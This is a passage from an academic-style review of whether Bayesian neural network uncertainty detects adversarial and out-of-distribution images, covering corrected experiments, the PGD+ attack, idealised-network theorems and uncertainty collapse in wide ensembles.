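Under the iterated attacks, adversarial images almost always had lower predictive entropy than ordinary ones, so a threshold on entropy would have accepted them and rejected the real photographs. Smith and Gal attributed this to the many photographs that were ambiguous to the network. Only mutual information was useful, and even in its best result, the adversarial image had the lower value in about a quarter of pairs of adversarial and ordinary images. Smith and Gal did not call dropout a convincing defence on its own.

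Smith and Gal also looked for uncertainty holes, regions far from the training data where mutual information is wrongly low. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, to describe each MNIST digit with two numbers. Then they turned points from all over that plane back into images and measured the mutual information for each. Some regions had low mutual information even though their images were nonsense, and the dropout network confidently classified one of these images as a 2. Smith and Gal attributed the holes to the dropout approximation, which covers only one peak of the posterior. A small ensemble of dropout networks removed some of the holes.

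### Errors in the published tests

Feng and colleagues checked the code of four papers that had reported robust Bayesian networks, including Smith and Gal's. These were all the such papers they knew of with public code that nobody had yet refuted. The code for all four contained the same mistake, a double softmax.

Attack software written for ordinary networks makes a Bayesian network look more robust than it is, because the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, gets applied twice. The software takes logits as input and applies the softmax itself, but a Bayesian network has to average its samples after the softmax, so it returns probabilities. With ten classes, the second softmax shrinks a probability of 1 for the right class to 0.23, and raises a probability of 0 to about 0.09 if another class has all the probability. The loss that the attacker is trying to raise then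 ranges only from about 1.5 to 2.5, while the true loss has no upper limit, and this weakens the attack.

Smith and Gal's code had two more faults. First, it left batch normalisation, a layer that rescales signals inside a network, in training mode. In that mode the layer uses the average and spread of the current batch of images, whereas at test time it should use fixed values. Because the code processed clean, noisy and adversarial images in separate batches, the detector could pick up differences between the batches instead of between the images. Second, the noisy images had pixel values up to 255, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1, which wiped out most of the content and made the images nearly identical. The network had very low mutual information on them, and this raised the AUC because the detector was supposed to accept these images.

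After fixing these faults, Feng and colleagues found no remaining evidence of detection. They plotted accuracy on the accepted images against the share of images rejected, a curve that should rise if the detector works. It was flat or falling, even for a ten-step attack that targeted only the label, and a threshold on mutual information did no better than one on predictive entropy. They then built a stronger attack, which first fools the network with dropout off and then takes 40 steps to lower the uncertainty score with dropout on. This attack cut accuracy to 2 percent and also fooled the detector. Galil and El-Yaniv had also done the most damage to a dropout network by attacking it with dropout off.

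The largest correction concerns two papers by Ginevra Carbone, Luca Bortolussi and colleagues, from 2020 and 2022. They have a theoretical argument that gradients vanish for an idealised Bayesian network, and they reported experiments that seemed to confirm it. Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theory. In the experiments, however, the logits were so large that the computation overflowed and returned a gradient of exactly zero for a large fraction of the images. A gradient attack does nothing to such an image, because the sign of zero is zero and no pixel moves. The code also averaged the gradients of the sampled networks instead of taking the gradient of the averaged prediction. Feng and colleagues corrected both this and the double softmax, and divided the logits by 100 while searching for the perturbation. They then tested the resulting images on the original, unscaled network, with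 a budget of 0.3:

| Network on MNIST | Attack | Reported accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| HMC | PGD, 40 steps | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Variational inference | PGD, 40 steps | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The reported figures hint that something was wrong. PGD is the stronger attack, yet both networks scored slightly higher against it than against FGSM. The HMC network's accuracy under attack was also about the same as its accuracy on clean images, which Feng and colleagues measured at 95.89 percent.

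The fourth paper, by Jiaru Zhang and colleagues (2021), proposed an extra training term to make Bayesian networks more robust. Its code attacked one randomly drawn network instead of the average, and its PGD step was more than ten thousand times the budget. A step that large moves every pixel to one end of its allowed range, so the search cannot settle in between. At a budget of 0.16, where the paper reported the largest benefit, accuracy under PGD fell from 11.4 to 4.2 percent after the corrections. Feng and colleagues also found the double softmax and averaged gradients in the code of a 2021 method for certifying robustness. Fixing these errors reduced the accuracy under attack of an HMC network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, from 40 percent to about 6 percent.

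All these mistakes weaken the attack. This pattern probably arises because researchers look harder for bugs when a new defence fails than when it works. Feng and colleagues recommend some simple checks. The gradient should never vanish during an attack on accuracy. Raising the budget should eventually break any network, and if it doesn't, the attack is probably faulty. If the averaged network still resists, the tester can attack a few fixed samples from the posterior instead.

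### Changing the label, then lowering the score

Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared HMC, dropout, variational inference with independent Gaussians, and function-space variational inference, a newer method that works with the distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights. They attacked the networks with 40 steps of PGD, using ten posterior samples at each step and the usual budgets for these datasets, 0.3, 0.1 and 8/255 respectively. The attack reduced the HMC network's accuracy from 99.3 to 0.6 percent on MNIST and from 92.3 to 6.7 percent on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian networks fell from about 94 percent to between 4 and 5 percent. Ordinary networks did about as badly, so the Bayesian methods did not usefully protect the predicted label.

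Feng and colleagues designed PGD+ to attack the uncertainty score in two stages. The first takes 40 steps to change the label. The second starts from the result and takes another 40 steps to lower the predictive entropy, while staying within the same budget around the original image. The second stage doesn't constrain the label, but lowering the entropy usually raises the probability of the top class, which by then is wrong. The attacker doesn't need to know the true label, because the first stage moves away from the network's own prediction. PGD+ did better than both 80 steps aimed at the label alone and an attack on a weighted sum of the two goals.

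The test set was half clean and half adversarial images. The detector rejects the images with the highest predictive entropy, and average selective accuracy is the accuracy on the accepted images, averaged over rejection rates from 0 to 99 percent. Suppose the network gets every clean image right and every adversarial one wrong. If the detector has rejected a share $r$ of the images, with $r$ below one half, accuracy on the rest is

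$$\frac{0.5}{1-r} \;\text{ for a perfect detector,} \qquad \frac{0.5-r}{1-r} \;\text{ for the worst one.}$$

Once half the images are rejected, the curve stays at 100 percent for the perfect detector and 0 percent for the worst. Feng and colleagues give the range of its average as 12.5 to 87.5 percent, which treats both curves as straight lines up to that point. The curves bend because the number of accepted images shrinks, so the exact limits are about 15.3 and 84.7 percent. Random rejection gives 50 percent.

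The table gives average selective accuracy in percent. The last two columns come from a separate test on images from a different dataset.

| Dataset and method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ | Different dataset, no attack | Different dataset, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 87 | 63 | 60 | 84 | 47 |
| MNIST, dropout | 83 | 25 | 27 | 84 | 20 |
| MNIST, variational | 75 | 35 | 20 | 84 | 18 |
| MNIST, function-space | 89 | 39 | 18 | 84 | 15 |
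| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 76 | 48 | 41 | 78 | 45 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 75 | 32 | 29 | 77 | 21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 62 | 31 | 25 | 75 | 17 |
| Fashion-MNIST, function-space | 70 | 31 | 24 | 77 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 77 | 23 | 20 | 78 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, variational | 82 | 20 | 20 | 79 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, function-space | 85 | 21 | 20 | 81 | 15 |

FGSM did not fool the detectors. Its single step left entropy higher than on clean images, as Rawat and colleagues also found. Three of the scores exceed the ceiling because many predictions stayed correct under the attack. PGD fooled the detectors, although it targeted only the label. For all three approximate methods, on every dataset, the detector did worse than random rejection, discarding clean images and keeping adversarial ones. PGD+ mostly lowered the score further. The dropout networks on MNIST failed at a budget of 0.3,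 while Li and Gal's second attack could change a pixel by up to 0.4 and still left their dropout networks uncertain. The networks and the attack code both differed, so it is hard to say which explains the gap.

### Images from a different dataset

Many people use Bayesian uncertainty to detect inputs that belong to none of a network's classes, rather than adversarial examples. Feng and colleagues tested this use by mixing each test set with an equal number of images from outside its classes. The MNIST networks were tested on clothing, the Fashion-MNIST networks on digits, and the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers. Any label a network gives these images is wrong, so an attacker only needs to lower the uncertainty score, without changing the label.

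Bayesian methods do well on this test without an attack, and the MNIST networks scored close to the maximum. Using PGD to lower the entropy of the out-of-distribution images reduced the three approximate methods to between 15 and 21 percent, at or near the minimum. The networks assigned lower uncertainty to slightly altered pictures of clothing than to the digits they had been trained on. HMC fell to 47 and 45 percent, roughly what random rejection would give. The weaker FGSM attack hardly affected the CIFAR-10 networks, but it reduced the function-space method on Fashion-MNIST to 29 percent.

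This failure matters more in practice than the loss of accuracy. An ordinary network can classify digits with less computation, and people usually choose a Bayesian one because its uncertainty should show when its predictions are unreliable. Feng and colleagues made that uncertainty misleading without altering the clean images, and they point out that an attacker could also have raised the uncertainty on those images.

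### How far the result reaches

The exception is HMC on MNIST, which kept 60 percent under PGD+, better than random, and made less extreme mistakes. Its average loss on accepted images was about 4.5, against 10 to 11 for the other methods. HMC was also the best method on Fashion-MNIST, though it fell below random there. A more faithful posterior may therefore give some real protection, but the experiment can't show how much. The HMC network had only 100,000 parameters, and its chain was short compared with those Izmailov and colleagues ran. It used 10,000 training images, took 20 steps per sample, and kept 100 samples after discarding the first 100. A longer chain might resist better, or a stronger attack might defeat this one. Feng and colleagues stopped once their attacks had broken the claims under test, without trying to minimize every figure.

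Another gap is that PGD+ and the detectors in the table use predictive entropy and leave out mutual information, the measure of epistemic uncertainty that had looked useful. In the original cats and dogs experiment, the two scores moved in opposite directions under attack, but in the corrected version mutual information had no advantage. That experiment used only one dropout network, and the comparison is missing for HMC samples, where mutual information ought to be most meaningful.

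The attack budgets were also large, with a change of 0.3 on MNIST covering almost a third of the brightness range. At smaller budgets, accuracy under attack varied a lot with the random seed and training settings, and the Bayesian networks showed no marked advantage over ordinary ones. Feng and colleagues did not measure how well the uncertainty score detects these smaller attacks, and they list this as future work.

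Some attacks require reading the network's weights and drawing samples from the posterior. *Who's Afraid of Thomas Bayes?* (Galinkin, 2021) tested two attacks that use only the network's answers. On CIFAR-10 they succeeded 57 to 87 percent of the time against dropout networks and 69 to 94 percent against ordinary ones. On MNIST the two kinds of network did about equally well. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so much of the difference could be noise, and Galinkin concluded that the two kinds are about equally vulnerable. The attacks did not try to lower the uncertainty score.

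### Ensembles, CLIP and newer reports of success

Feng and colleagues did not attack deep ensembles, but they cite Huimin Zeng and colleagues (2022), who successfully attacked the uncertainty estimates that ensembles give for inputs from outside the training domain. Ensembles also failed at ordinary attack budgets in the studies by Galil and El-Yaniv and by Ledda and colleagues. These studies used different scores and tests, so their results don't show whether an ensemble would keep more than the 60 percent that HMC kept.

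Testing CLIP helps show whether the problem is confined to small networks. CLIP is a single, non-Bayesian network, so the only score to examine is predictive entropy. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* used 100-step attacks with a budget of 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record. Average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 64 percent to under 5 percent. Entropy also fell on most datasets, although none of the three attacks targeted it, as happened when PGD attacked the Bayesian networks. The paper retrains CLIP's image encoder so that the strength of evidence for each class stays the same when an attacker alters the image. The retrained model keeps 31 percent accuracy under the strongest of the three attacks. Its uncertainty is also better calibrated, but the paper again shows this under attacks on the label, not on the uncertainty.

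Some recent papers still report that uncertainty estimates detect adversarial inputs. Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, trained a network to recognise grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets in simulated images. They ran it 100 times per image with dropout on and used the variance across runs as the uncertainty score. For one grenade image, the variance was 0.22 before any attack. PGD caused the network to misclassify the image as a landmine, and the variance rose to 2.5 at a perturbation budget of 0.02 and to 5.6 at 0.03. FGSM raised it less, to at most 0.56.

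Lekhak and colleagues did not use adaptive attacks, and they show the effect of attacks on only that one image. The reported variance of 5.6 must come from the raw logits, because the variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25. If an attack pushes the logit of the wrong class very high, dropping units will make that logit vary a lot, even if every run gives the wrong class a probability close to 1. A high logit variance may therefore show only that the attack pushed the logit further than it needed to. An attacker who knew about the score could stop at a smaller logit. Lekhak and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work against every attack, and they present it as a proof of concept. A missed detection in mine clearance can kill someone, so the method should be tested against adaptive attacks before any use in the field.

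*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case with a different kind of detector. It compares batches of incoming images, rather than single images, with a reference set of clean ones, using the signals in the classifier's second-to-last layer. One statistic compares how widely the two sets spread. The other compares how the signals respond when random noise is added to each image. The method then repeatedly shuffles the two sets together and splits them at random to measure how large a difference arises by chance. This fixes the false alarm rate in advance. With batches of only ten images and an attack budget of 4/255, it detected the attack almost every time, and Zhou and colleagues report that it also withstood an adaptive attack designed against it.

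This method measures uncertainty as spread among images, not disagreement among networks sampled from a posterior, so its success does not show that the Bayesian score works under attack. The test can show that something is wrong with a batch, but not which image to refuse. The smallest share of adversarial images that Zhou and colleagues tried was 20 percent, and an attacker who needs only one wrong answer could hide a single adversarial image among many clean ones. Because the test checks for any change in the distribution, a harmless shift, such as a new camera, may also trigger it.

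## What the theorems about ideal Bayesian networks prove

HMC held up better than the three less computationally demanding methods that Feng and colleagues attacked. One could therefore argue that Bayesian inference is sound and the failures come from approximating it badly. Two theoretical results support this argument. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved that a Bayesian network has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. A separate group proved that the gradients an attacker would follow average to zero in a very wide Bayesian network. Researchers disagree about whether any real network comes close to meeting the assumptions of these proofs.

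### Two conditions and a short proof

Gal and Smith consider a classifier with two classes, 0 and 1. The averaged probability of class 1, $\bar p(x)$, varies continuously with the input. A prediction is confident if $\bar p$ is above $1-\epsilon$ or below $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance on probability, such as 0.1, not a perturbation budget. They define an adversarial example as either an input far from the training data that gets a confident prediction, or an input that has been changed slightly so that one confident prediction becomes the opposite one.

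The invariance condition requires the model to share the symmetries of the data. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat when shifted slightly to the left. Gal and Smith extend the training set, in theory, with every input that such label-preserving changes can produce from the training inputs. Every network in the posterior must give the right answer with probability 1 on this augmented set. Nobody can train on infinitely many images, so the architecture has to have the invariances built in.

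Each augmented training point has a ball around it inside which the averaged prediction stays confident. The uncertainty condition requires the mutual information to exceed $H(\epsilon)$, the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $\epsilon$, everywhere outside these balls. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, $H(\epsilon)$ is 0.47 bits.

The proof starts at an augmented training point with label 1. Every network outputs 1 there, so $\bar p = 1$, and by continuity $\bar p$ stays above $1-\epsilon$ within some radius. This shows that the balls exist. Any input inside a ball gets a confident answer that matches the label at the centre, so a change that stays inside cannot flip the answer. For any input outside the balls, the entropy of the averaged prediction is at least as large as the mutual information, so

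$$H(\bar p) \;\ge\; I(y;w) \;>\; H(\epsilon) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \epsilon < \bar p < 1-\epsilon$$

The last step holds because the entropy of a two-way choice rises until the probabilities are fifty-fifty, then falls symmetrically. The prediction is therefore not confident, so the input cannot be adversarial. This completes the proof, because every input is either inside a ball or outside all of them.

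Most of the conclusion comes directly from the uncertainty condition, which assumes that the network is never confident away from the data. If each sampled network is certain of its own answer, 0.47 bits of mutual information means that at least one network in ten disagrees with the majority at every input away from the data. The condition therefore assumes that the networks do not share errors there. An attacker who searches that region for a confident error is searching for an input where the assumption fails, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the search to fail.

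The invariance condition mainly keeps the result from being trivial. A program that answers only when an input nearly matches a stored example also has no adversarial examples, but it refuses almost every input. The condition also matters somewhat for safety. If the augmented set lacks some valid images, a ball around a 3 could contain a real 8. The network would confidently classify it as a 3, and that answer would count as correct under the proof.

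Gal and Smith describe their argument as "not an 'existence' proof", meaning it does not show that any network satisfies the conditions. They add that the uncertainty condition cannot hold for every architecture, and that even some Gaussian processes fail it because their uncertainty rises too slowly or not at all.

### HMC on digits with a known density

Experiments have to show whether real inference comes close to this ideal. They require knowing how far an image lies from the data, which nobody knows for real photographs, so Gal and Smith built a dataset where this distance is known. As in the search for uncertainty holes, they used an autoencoder to map each MNIST image to a point on a plane. They kept the points for the digits 0, 1 and 4 and centered a small Gaussian on each point. The sum of these Gaussians gives a probability density over the plane. They drew 5,000 points from this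 density and turned them back into images for training.

A small convolutional network sampled with HMC behaved much as the uncertainty condition requires. Over a grid covering the plane, its mutual information was high where the density was low, without the uncertainty holes that dropout leaves. Gal and Smith then attacked the network with a momentum-based iterative gradient attack that had won a 2017 competition, and compared its effect with that of random noise of the same size.

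| Budget and network | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise | Entropy after attack | Entropy after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, HMC | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 0.1, ordinary | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 0.2, HMC | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 0.2, ordinary | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

This is the best experimental evidence that approximation causes these failures. At the larger budget, the attack changed nearly all of the ordinary network's predicted labels, and the network gave the wrong labels with almost full confidence. Against HMC, the attack was only slightly more effective than noise, and the entropy of the predictions rose.

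Noise also changed the HMC network's label at least three times as often as the ordinary network's. The attack tried only to change the label, not to lower the uncertainty score. It drew a new network for every gradient. The same shortcut made another Bayesian defence look strong until Zimmermann averaged over many draws, though the momentum in this attack does some averaging too. The dataset has only three digits on a two-dimensional surface. It also contains ambiguous images, which the theorem excludes, as Gal and Smith acknowledge. On the full MNIST dataset, with a larger budget, Feng and colleagues' HMC network kept under 1 percent accuracy.

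### Why slopes off the data surface cancel

The other line of theory does not require the network to be uncertain. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but real digits vary in far fewer ways, so they occupy something like a thin surface in the space of possible images. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Wicker and colleagues (2020) considered a network with unlimited training data and enough width to fit them perfectly. All the networks in its posterior give the same, correct answers everywhere on the surface, so an attacker has to move off it, in directions where the data do not determine the network's output.

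Suppose that an input has only two coordinates and all the data lie on the line $x_2 = 0$. Let the logit of the right class be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3 + a\,x_2$$

Every value of $a$ fits the data equally well. An ordinary network ends up with one value, say $a = 1$, and an attacker who sees it can flip the label by lowering $x_2$ past $-3$. If the posterior gives equal weight to $a = 1$ and $a = -1$, the average slope at $x_2 = 0$ is zero, so the gradient gives an attacker no direction to follow. If the attacker moves to $x_2 = 10$ anyway, one network has a logit of 13 and the other of −7, so the averaged probability of the right class is almost exactly one half. However far the attacker goes, that probability never falls below one half, and the mutual information rises to nearly one bit, as it should in a Bayesian safeguard.

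Carbone and colleagues argued that the cancellation is general. For any network that fits the data, they add a function that is zero on the surface and, at a chosen point, reverses the network's slope in directions leading off the surface. A wide enough network can represent the sum. Both networks fit the data equally well, so under a flat prior they get the same posterior weight, and their slopes in those directions cancel.

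The step from pairs to averages has a gap. For the average to vanish, all the networks with a given slope must together have the same posterior probability as all those with the opposite slope, and the existence of pairs does not guarantee that. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the earlier step as a conjecture and prove it by another route. A very wide Bayesian network with independent Gaussian priors behaves like a Gaussian process, whose average prediction is a weighted sum over the training points:

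$$m(x) = \sum_i c_i\,K(x, x_i)$$

The coefficients $c_i$ depend on the training data but not on $x$, and the kernel $K$ measures how similar two inputs are. Take a kernel that depends on the dot product, $K(x, x') = g(x \cdot x')$, and a direction $v$ perpendicular to the surface. The slope in that direction is

$$\nabla_v\, m(x) = \sum_i c_i\, g'(x \cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i) = 0$$

Each term is zero because every training point lies in the surface and $v$ is perpendicular to the surface. The argument extends to the kernels of common wide networks and holds for any amount of data. But it requires the surface to be flat (a linear subspace), so that one direction is perpendicular to all the training points. Bortolussi and colleagues expect it to hold approximately on curved surfaces if only nearby training points influence a prediction.

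The 2022 proof is more informative than the 2020 theorem because it concerns the gradient of the network's output rather than the gradient of the loss. A smooth loss that cannot go below zero has zero gradient wherever it equals zero, even for a single network, so averaging over networks adds nothing when the loss is exactly zero.

Bortolussi and colleagues checked the prediction on data along a line in the plane. With 512 hidden units, the average slope perpendicular to the line was 0.123 for an ordinary network and between 0.013 and 0.048 for HMC, depending on the assumed noise. The slopes of the individual sampled networks still varied, which is consistent with the theory.

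### What the vanishing gradient does not cover

An attack can still use a small gradient. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so a slope of 0.013 produces the same full-sized step as a slope of 13, provided the sign is still meaningful. Carbone and colleagues make this point, and add that no rigorous diagnostic shows how near a given network is to the limit and that the theorem guarantees nothing about networks trained on finite data.

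The cancellation also applies only to inputs on the surface. Bortolussi and colleagues plotted the average gradient in the infinitely wide case, and it was not zero off the surface. An attacker could therefore take one random step off the surface and follow the gradient from there.

Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, used a genetic algorithm instead of gradients. It starts from random perturbations within the budget, scores each by how much it raises the loss, keeps the better ones, recombines and mutates them, and repeats. With HMC networks on MNIST, PGD left accuracy near 95 percent, while the genetic search fooled the networks on up to 40 percent of the images where gradient attacks had failed. The networks were therefore still vulnerable to perturbations that the gradient attacks had missed. PGD ran for only five steps,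 which may account for part of the gap.

Bortolussi and colleagues found that Bayesian networks were also more robust to ZOO, a gradient-free attack. ZOO estimates the gradient by querying the network at neighbouring inputs, so if the true gradient vanishes, the estimate does too. Yuan and colleagues found that ZOO did about as well as PGD against HMC, and worse than the genetic search.

The theorem also does not protect the uncertainty score, because it concerns the average slope, while mutual information depends on how much the networks differ. An attacker who wants to lower the score also usually starts away from the surface. For example, the second stage of PGD+ begins from an image that the first stage has already altered, and a picture of clothing shown to a digit classifier is not on the surface of digits.

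### Errors on the surface itself

With limited data, a network can also be wrong on the surface where the data lie. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this by training a network to classify which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had radii 1 and 1.3. They trained the network on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million more. They then ran a gradient search that pulled the point back onto its own sphere after every step, so the correct label never changed. The search found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

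Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every model. If a classifier gets a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong in $n$ dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 percent gives a distance of about 0.10, and one in a million gives only 0.21. The limit comes from the geometry of the sphere and holds for any set of points that takes up a given share of it. Averaging over a posterior therefore does not escape it. A Bayesian model can avoid confident errors by declining to answer, but if it declines 1 percent of the sphere, most of the points it accepts lie close to one that it declines. That helps an attacker who wants good inputs to look doubtful. Real images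 do not spread evenly over a sphere, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) judges that this geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

*Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (Bekasov and Murray, 2018) applied Bayesian inference to the same problem. It used logistic regression on the squares of the 500 coordinates, a model simple enough for accurate posterior sampling, and trained it on 1,000 points. The model's possible boundaries are ellipsoids, and the correct one is a sphere, which the model represents with 500 equal weights. The attack kept each input on its original sphere and maximised the probability of the wrong class. With two classes, raising that probability above one half also lowers the predictive entropy, so the attack tested the uncertainty estimate as well as the predicted label.

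| Method | Average probability of the right class on ordinary points | Highest probability of the wrong class under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Single best model | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Bootstrap, models trained on resampled data | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Laplace, one Gaussian fitted at the posterior's peak | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 |
| Accurate sampling | 0.976 | 0.558 |
| Accurate sampling, prior with a shared mean | 1.000 | 0.341 |

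Accurate sampling reduced the model's confidence in its worst error from near certainty to slightly above 50%, which any sensible threshold would reject. The last two rows differ only in the prior. The first prior treats the 500 weights as independent. The second draws them around a common mean that the model learns, which makes nearly equal weights likely. With the second prior, the attack never produced a wrong label and the model lost no confidence on ordinary points. Bekasov and Murray tried that prior because they knew the correct decision boundary was a sphere. They expect the choice of prior to matter more in deep networks, where nobody has comparable knowledge.

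The variational result is evidence that approximation error does not explain everything. The variational posterior was visibly wrong, because it excluded the large weights that fit the data best, yet it did nearly as well as accurate sampling. A richer variational family matched the true posterior better but did worse, at 0.678.

The uncertainty condition also depends on the prior, because exact inference alone does not guarantee that uncertainty grows away from the data. If a model can represent only straight lines, two noise-free points determine the line, and the epistemic uncertainty is then zero at every input, however distant. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) found that exact inference in infinitely wide networks with common architectures does not necessarily give high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, and that finite networks behave consistently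 with this. An earlier version of that work, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021), gives an example where uncertainty does grow away from the data, a Gaussian process with a radial basis function kernel, in which similarity fades with distance. Such a model probably has low coverage, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions most new valid inputs are far from every training point.

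A better sampler helps only if the prior and the architecture produce the right posterior. The attack by Grosse and colleagues on a Gaussian process classifier is consistent with this, since that model has no weights to sample and poor weight sampling therefore can't explain its vulnerability. Because the attack transferred to Bayesian neural networks, they concluded that the two kinds of model learn similar uncertainty features.

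### Whether anyone can check the conditions

Applying Gal and Smith's theorem to a real network requires showing that the network shares every symmetry of its data. The symmetry of the two spheres is rotation, and a rotation-invariant model needs only one training point from each sphere. Nobody has a full list of the symmetries of photographs, a difficulty that both Gal and Smith and Carbone and colleagues acknowledge. Gal and Smith suggest high test accuracy as indirect evidence, because a model with zero expected error must respect the symmetries almost everywhere. But "almost everywhere" leaves out the rare inputs that a search finds, and a search found errors in the spheres network even though it had made none on 20 million test points.

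The uncertainty condition must hold for every input outside the balls. Gal and Smith could check it on a grid because their images came from a two-dimensional plane. A grid over 784 pixels with just two brightness levels each would have about $10^{236}$ points. An attack can refute the condition by finding one confident prediction far from the data, but a failed attack does not confirm it. Checking the condition also requires the mutual information under the true posterior, which researchers can approximate well only for small networks.

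HMC did badly in its one direct test. Feng and colleagues gave their HMC digit classifier altered pictures of clothing, and many of these must have had entropy as low as that of real digits. Their mutual information must have been low too, since it can't exceed entropy. That network almost certainly does not meet the condition, though Feng and colleagues leave open whether HMC would do better on larger networks.

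## Why disagreement between models misses some errors

Sampled networks can agree on a wrong answer for different reasons, and the right remedy depends on the reason. Some sampling methods draw networks that are all close variants of one solution. Very large networks tend to give nearly the same output whatever their random initialization. Networks trained on the same data also learn the same mistakes from it, and neither a better sampler nor a larger ensemble helps much with those.

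### Holes left by dropout

Smith and Gal had found uncertainty holes in a dropout network, but mapping one network could not show whether dropout caused them. Gal and Smith therefore compared dropout with HMC on a grid of points from a two-dimensional map of MNIST digits. The mutual information values from the two methods broadly correlated, but for some images far from any digit, dropout gave a value of zero and HMC did not. The posterior therefore contains networks that disagree about these images, and dropout did not sample them.

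Dropout samples all come from a single set of trained weights, so they can easily agree on a wrong answer. Suppose a nonsense image gives one class a logit 40 higher than any other. Switching off random units might cut that lead to 30 in one run and 15 in another. Even a lead of 15 gives a probability above 0.99999, so every run confidently predicts the same class.

An attacker can find the holes without gradients. Gal and Smith measured the network's uncertainty at each grid point, picked the points farthest from any training digit that still had low mutual information, and generated images from them. About 76 percent of the images got a probability above 0.9 for some digit, compared with 60 percent for a one-step gradient attack. They generated only 15 images, too few to rank the two methods. The grid search is practical only because the map has two dimensions.

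As in Smith and Gal's experiment, an ensemble of dropout networks covered some of the holes, while an ensemble of ordinary networks, with dropout switched off, left more open. Under the momentum attack that Gal and Smith had also used against HMC, an ensemble of four dropout networks reduced the share of changed labels from 37 to 26 percent at a budget of 0.1, and from 91 to 79 percent at 0.175. On photographs of cats and dogs, an ensemble of five networks raised the AUC for spotting attacked images from 0.63 to 0.77. Those AUCs may be too high, because the test followed the set-up of Smith and Gal, whose code Feng and colleagues later found to be faulty. The attack was also not designed to lower the score used to spot attacked images.

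### Why disagreement shrinks as networks grow

Holes are local, but epistemic uncertainty can also shrink across all inputs at once. A model with more parameters can fit the same data in more ways, so its samples should disagree more. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) tested this in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* on networks with two hidden layers, varying the layer width and the number of training images. They measured mutual information with ensembles of ten networks and with 30 dropout runs.

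On MNIST, more training data lowered the uncertainty, as expected, but so did more parameters. On CIFAR-10, the uncertainty was lowest in large networks trained on few images, where theory predicts it should be highest. This collapse made it harder to detect images from a different dataset. Large networks trained on little data, and small networks trained on a lot, were less uncertain about photographs of house numbers than about CIFAR-10 test images, so a detector based on the uncertainty score did worse than guessing. Fellaji and Pennerath had no explanation for the failure in small networks. The problem did not show up in accuracy, because larger networks were somewhat more accurate.

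A convolutional ensemble had a related problem when trained on fewer than about a thousand CIFAR-10 images. Its uncertainty rose as the training data increased, and was no higher on the images it got wrong than on the ones it got right.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposed an explanation that starts from averaging. Suppose someone trains many networks, sorts them into groups of $M$, and treats the average of each group as one model. The disagreement among all the networks then splits exactly into two parts:

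$$I(y;\,\text{network}) = I(y;\,\text{group}) + I(y;\,\text{network} \mid \text{group})$$

The first part is disagreement between the groups' averages, and the second is disagreement within the groups. As $M$ grows, every group's average approaches the same limit, so the first part goes to zero. Someone who sees only the group averages would then measure no epistemic uncertainty, even if the networks within each group disagree just as much as before.

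Kirsch showed this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, grouped first as 24 single networks, then as 12 pairs, and so on up to two groups of 12. Every arrangement has the same overall average, so accuracy cannot change. But mutual information between groups fell steadily as the groups grew, and detection of house numbers slowly got worse. The same collapse occurred in a small regression problem and in groups of random forests, which contain no neural networks.

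He hypothesizes that a wide network already works like such a group, because its layers average over many units that could each have supported a separate answer. Ten wide networks would then behave like ten large groups. He trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST at widths from 1 to 128 times a small base size and measured their mutual information on digits and on pictures of clothing. The last column gives the AUC for using mutual information to tell digits from clothing.

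| Width | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | Accuracy on digits | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 98.0% | 0.824 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 98.5% | 0.842 |
| 32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 98.7% | 0.847 |
| 128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 98.5% | 0.848 |

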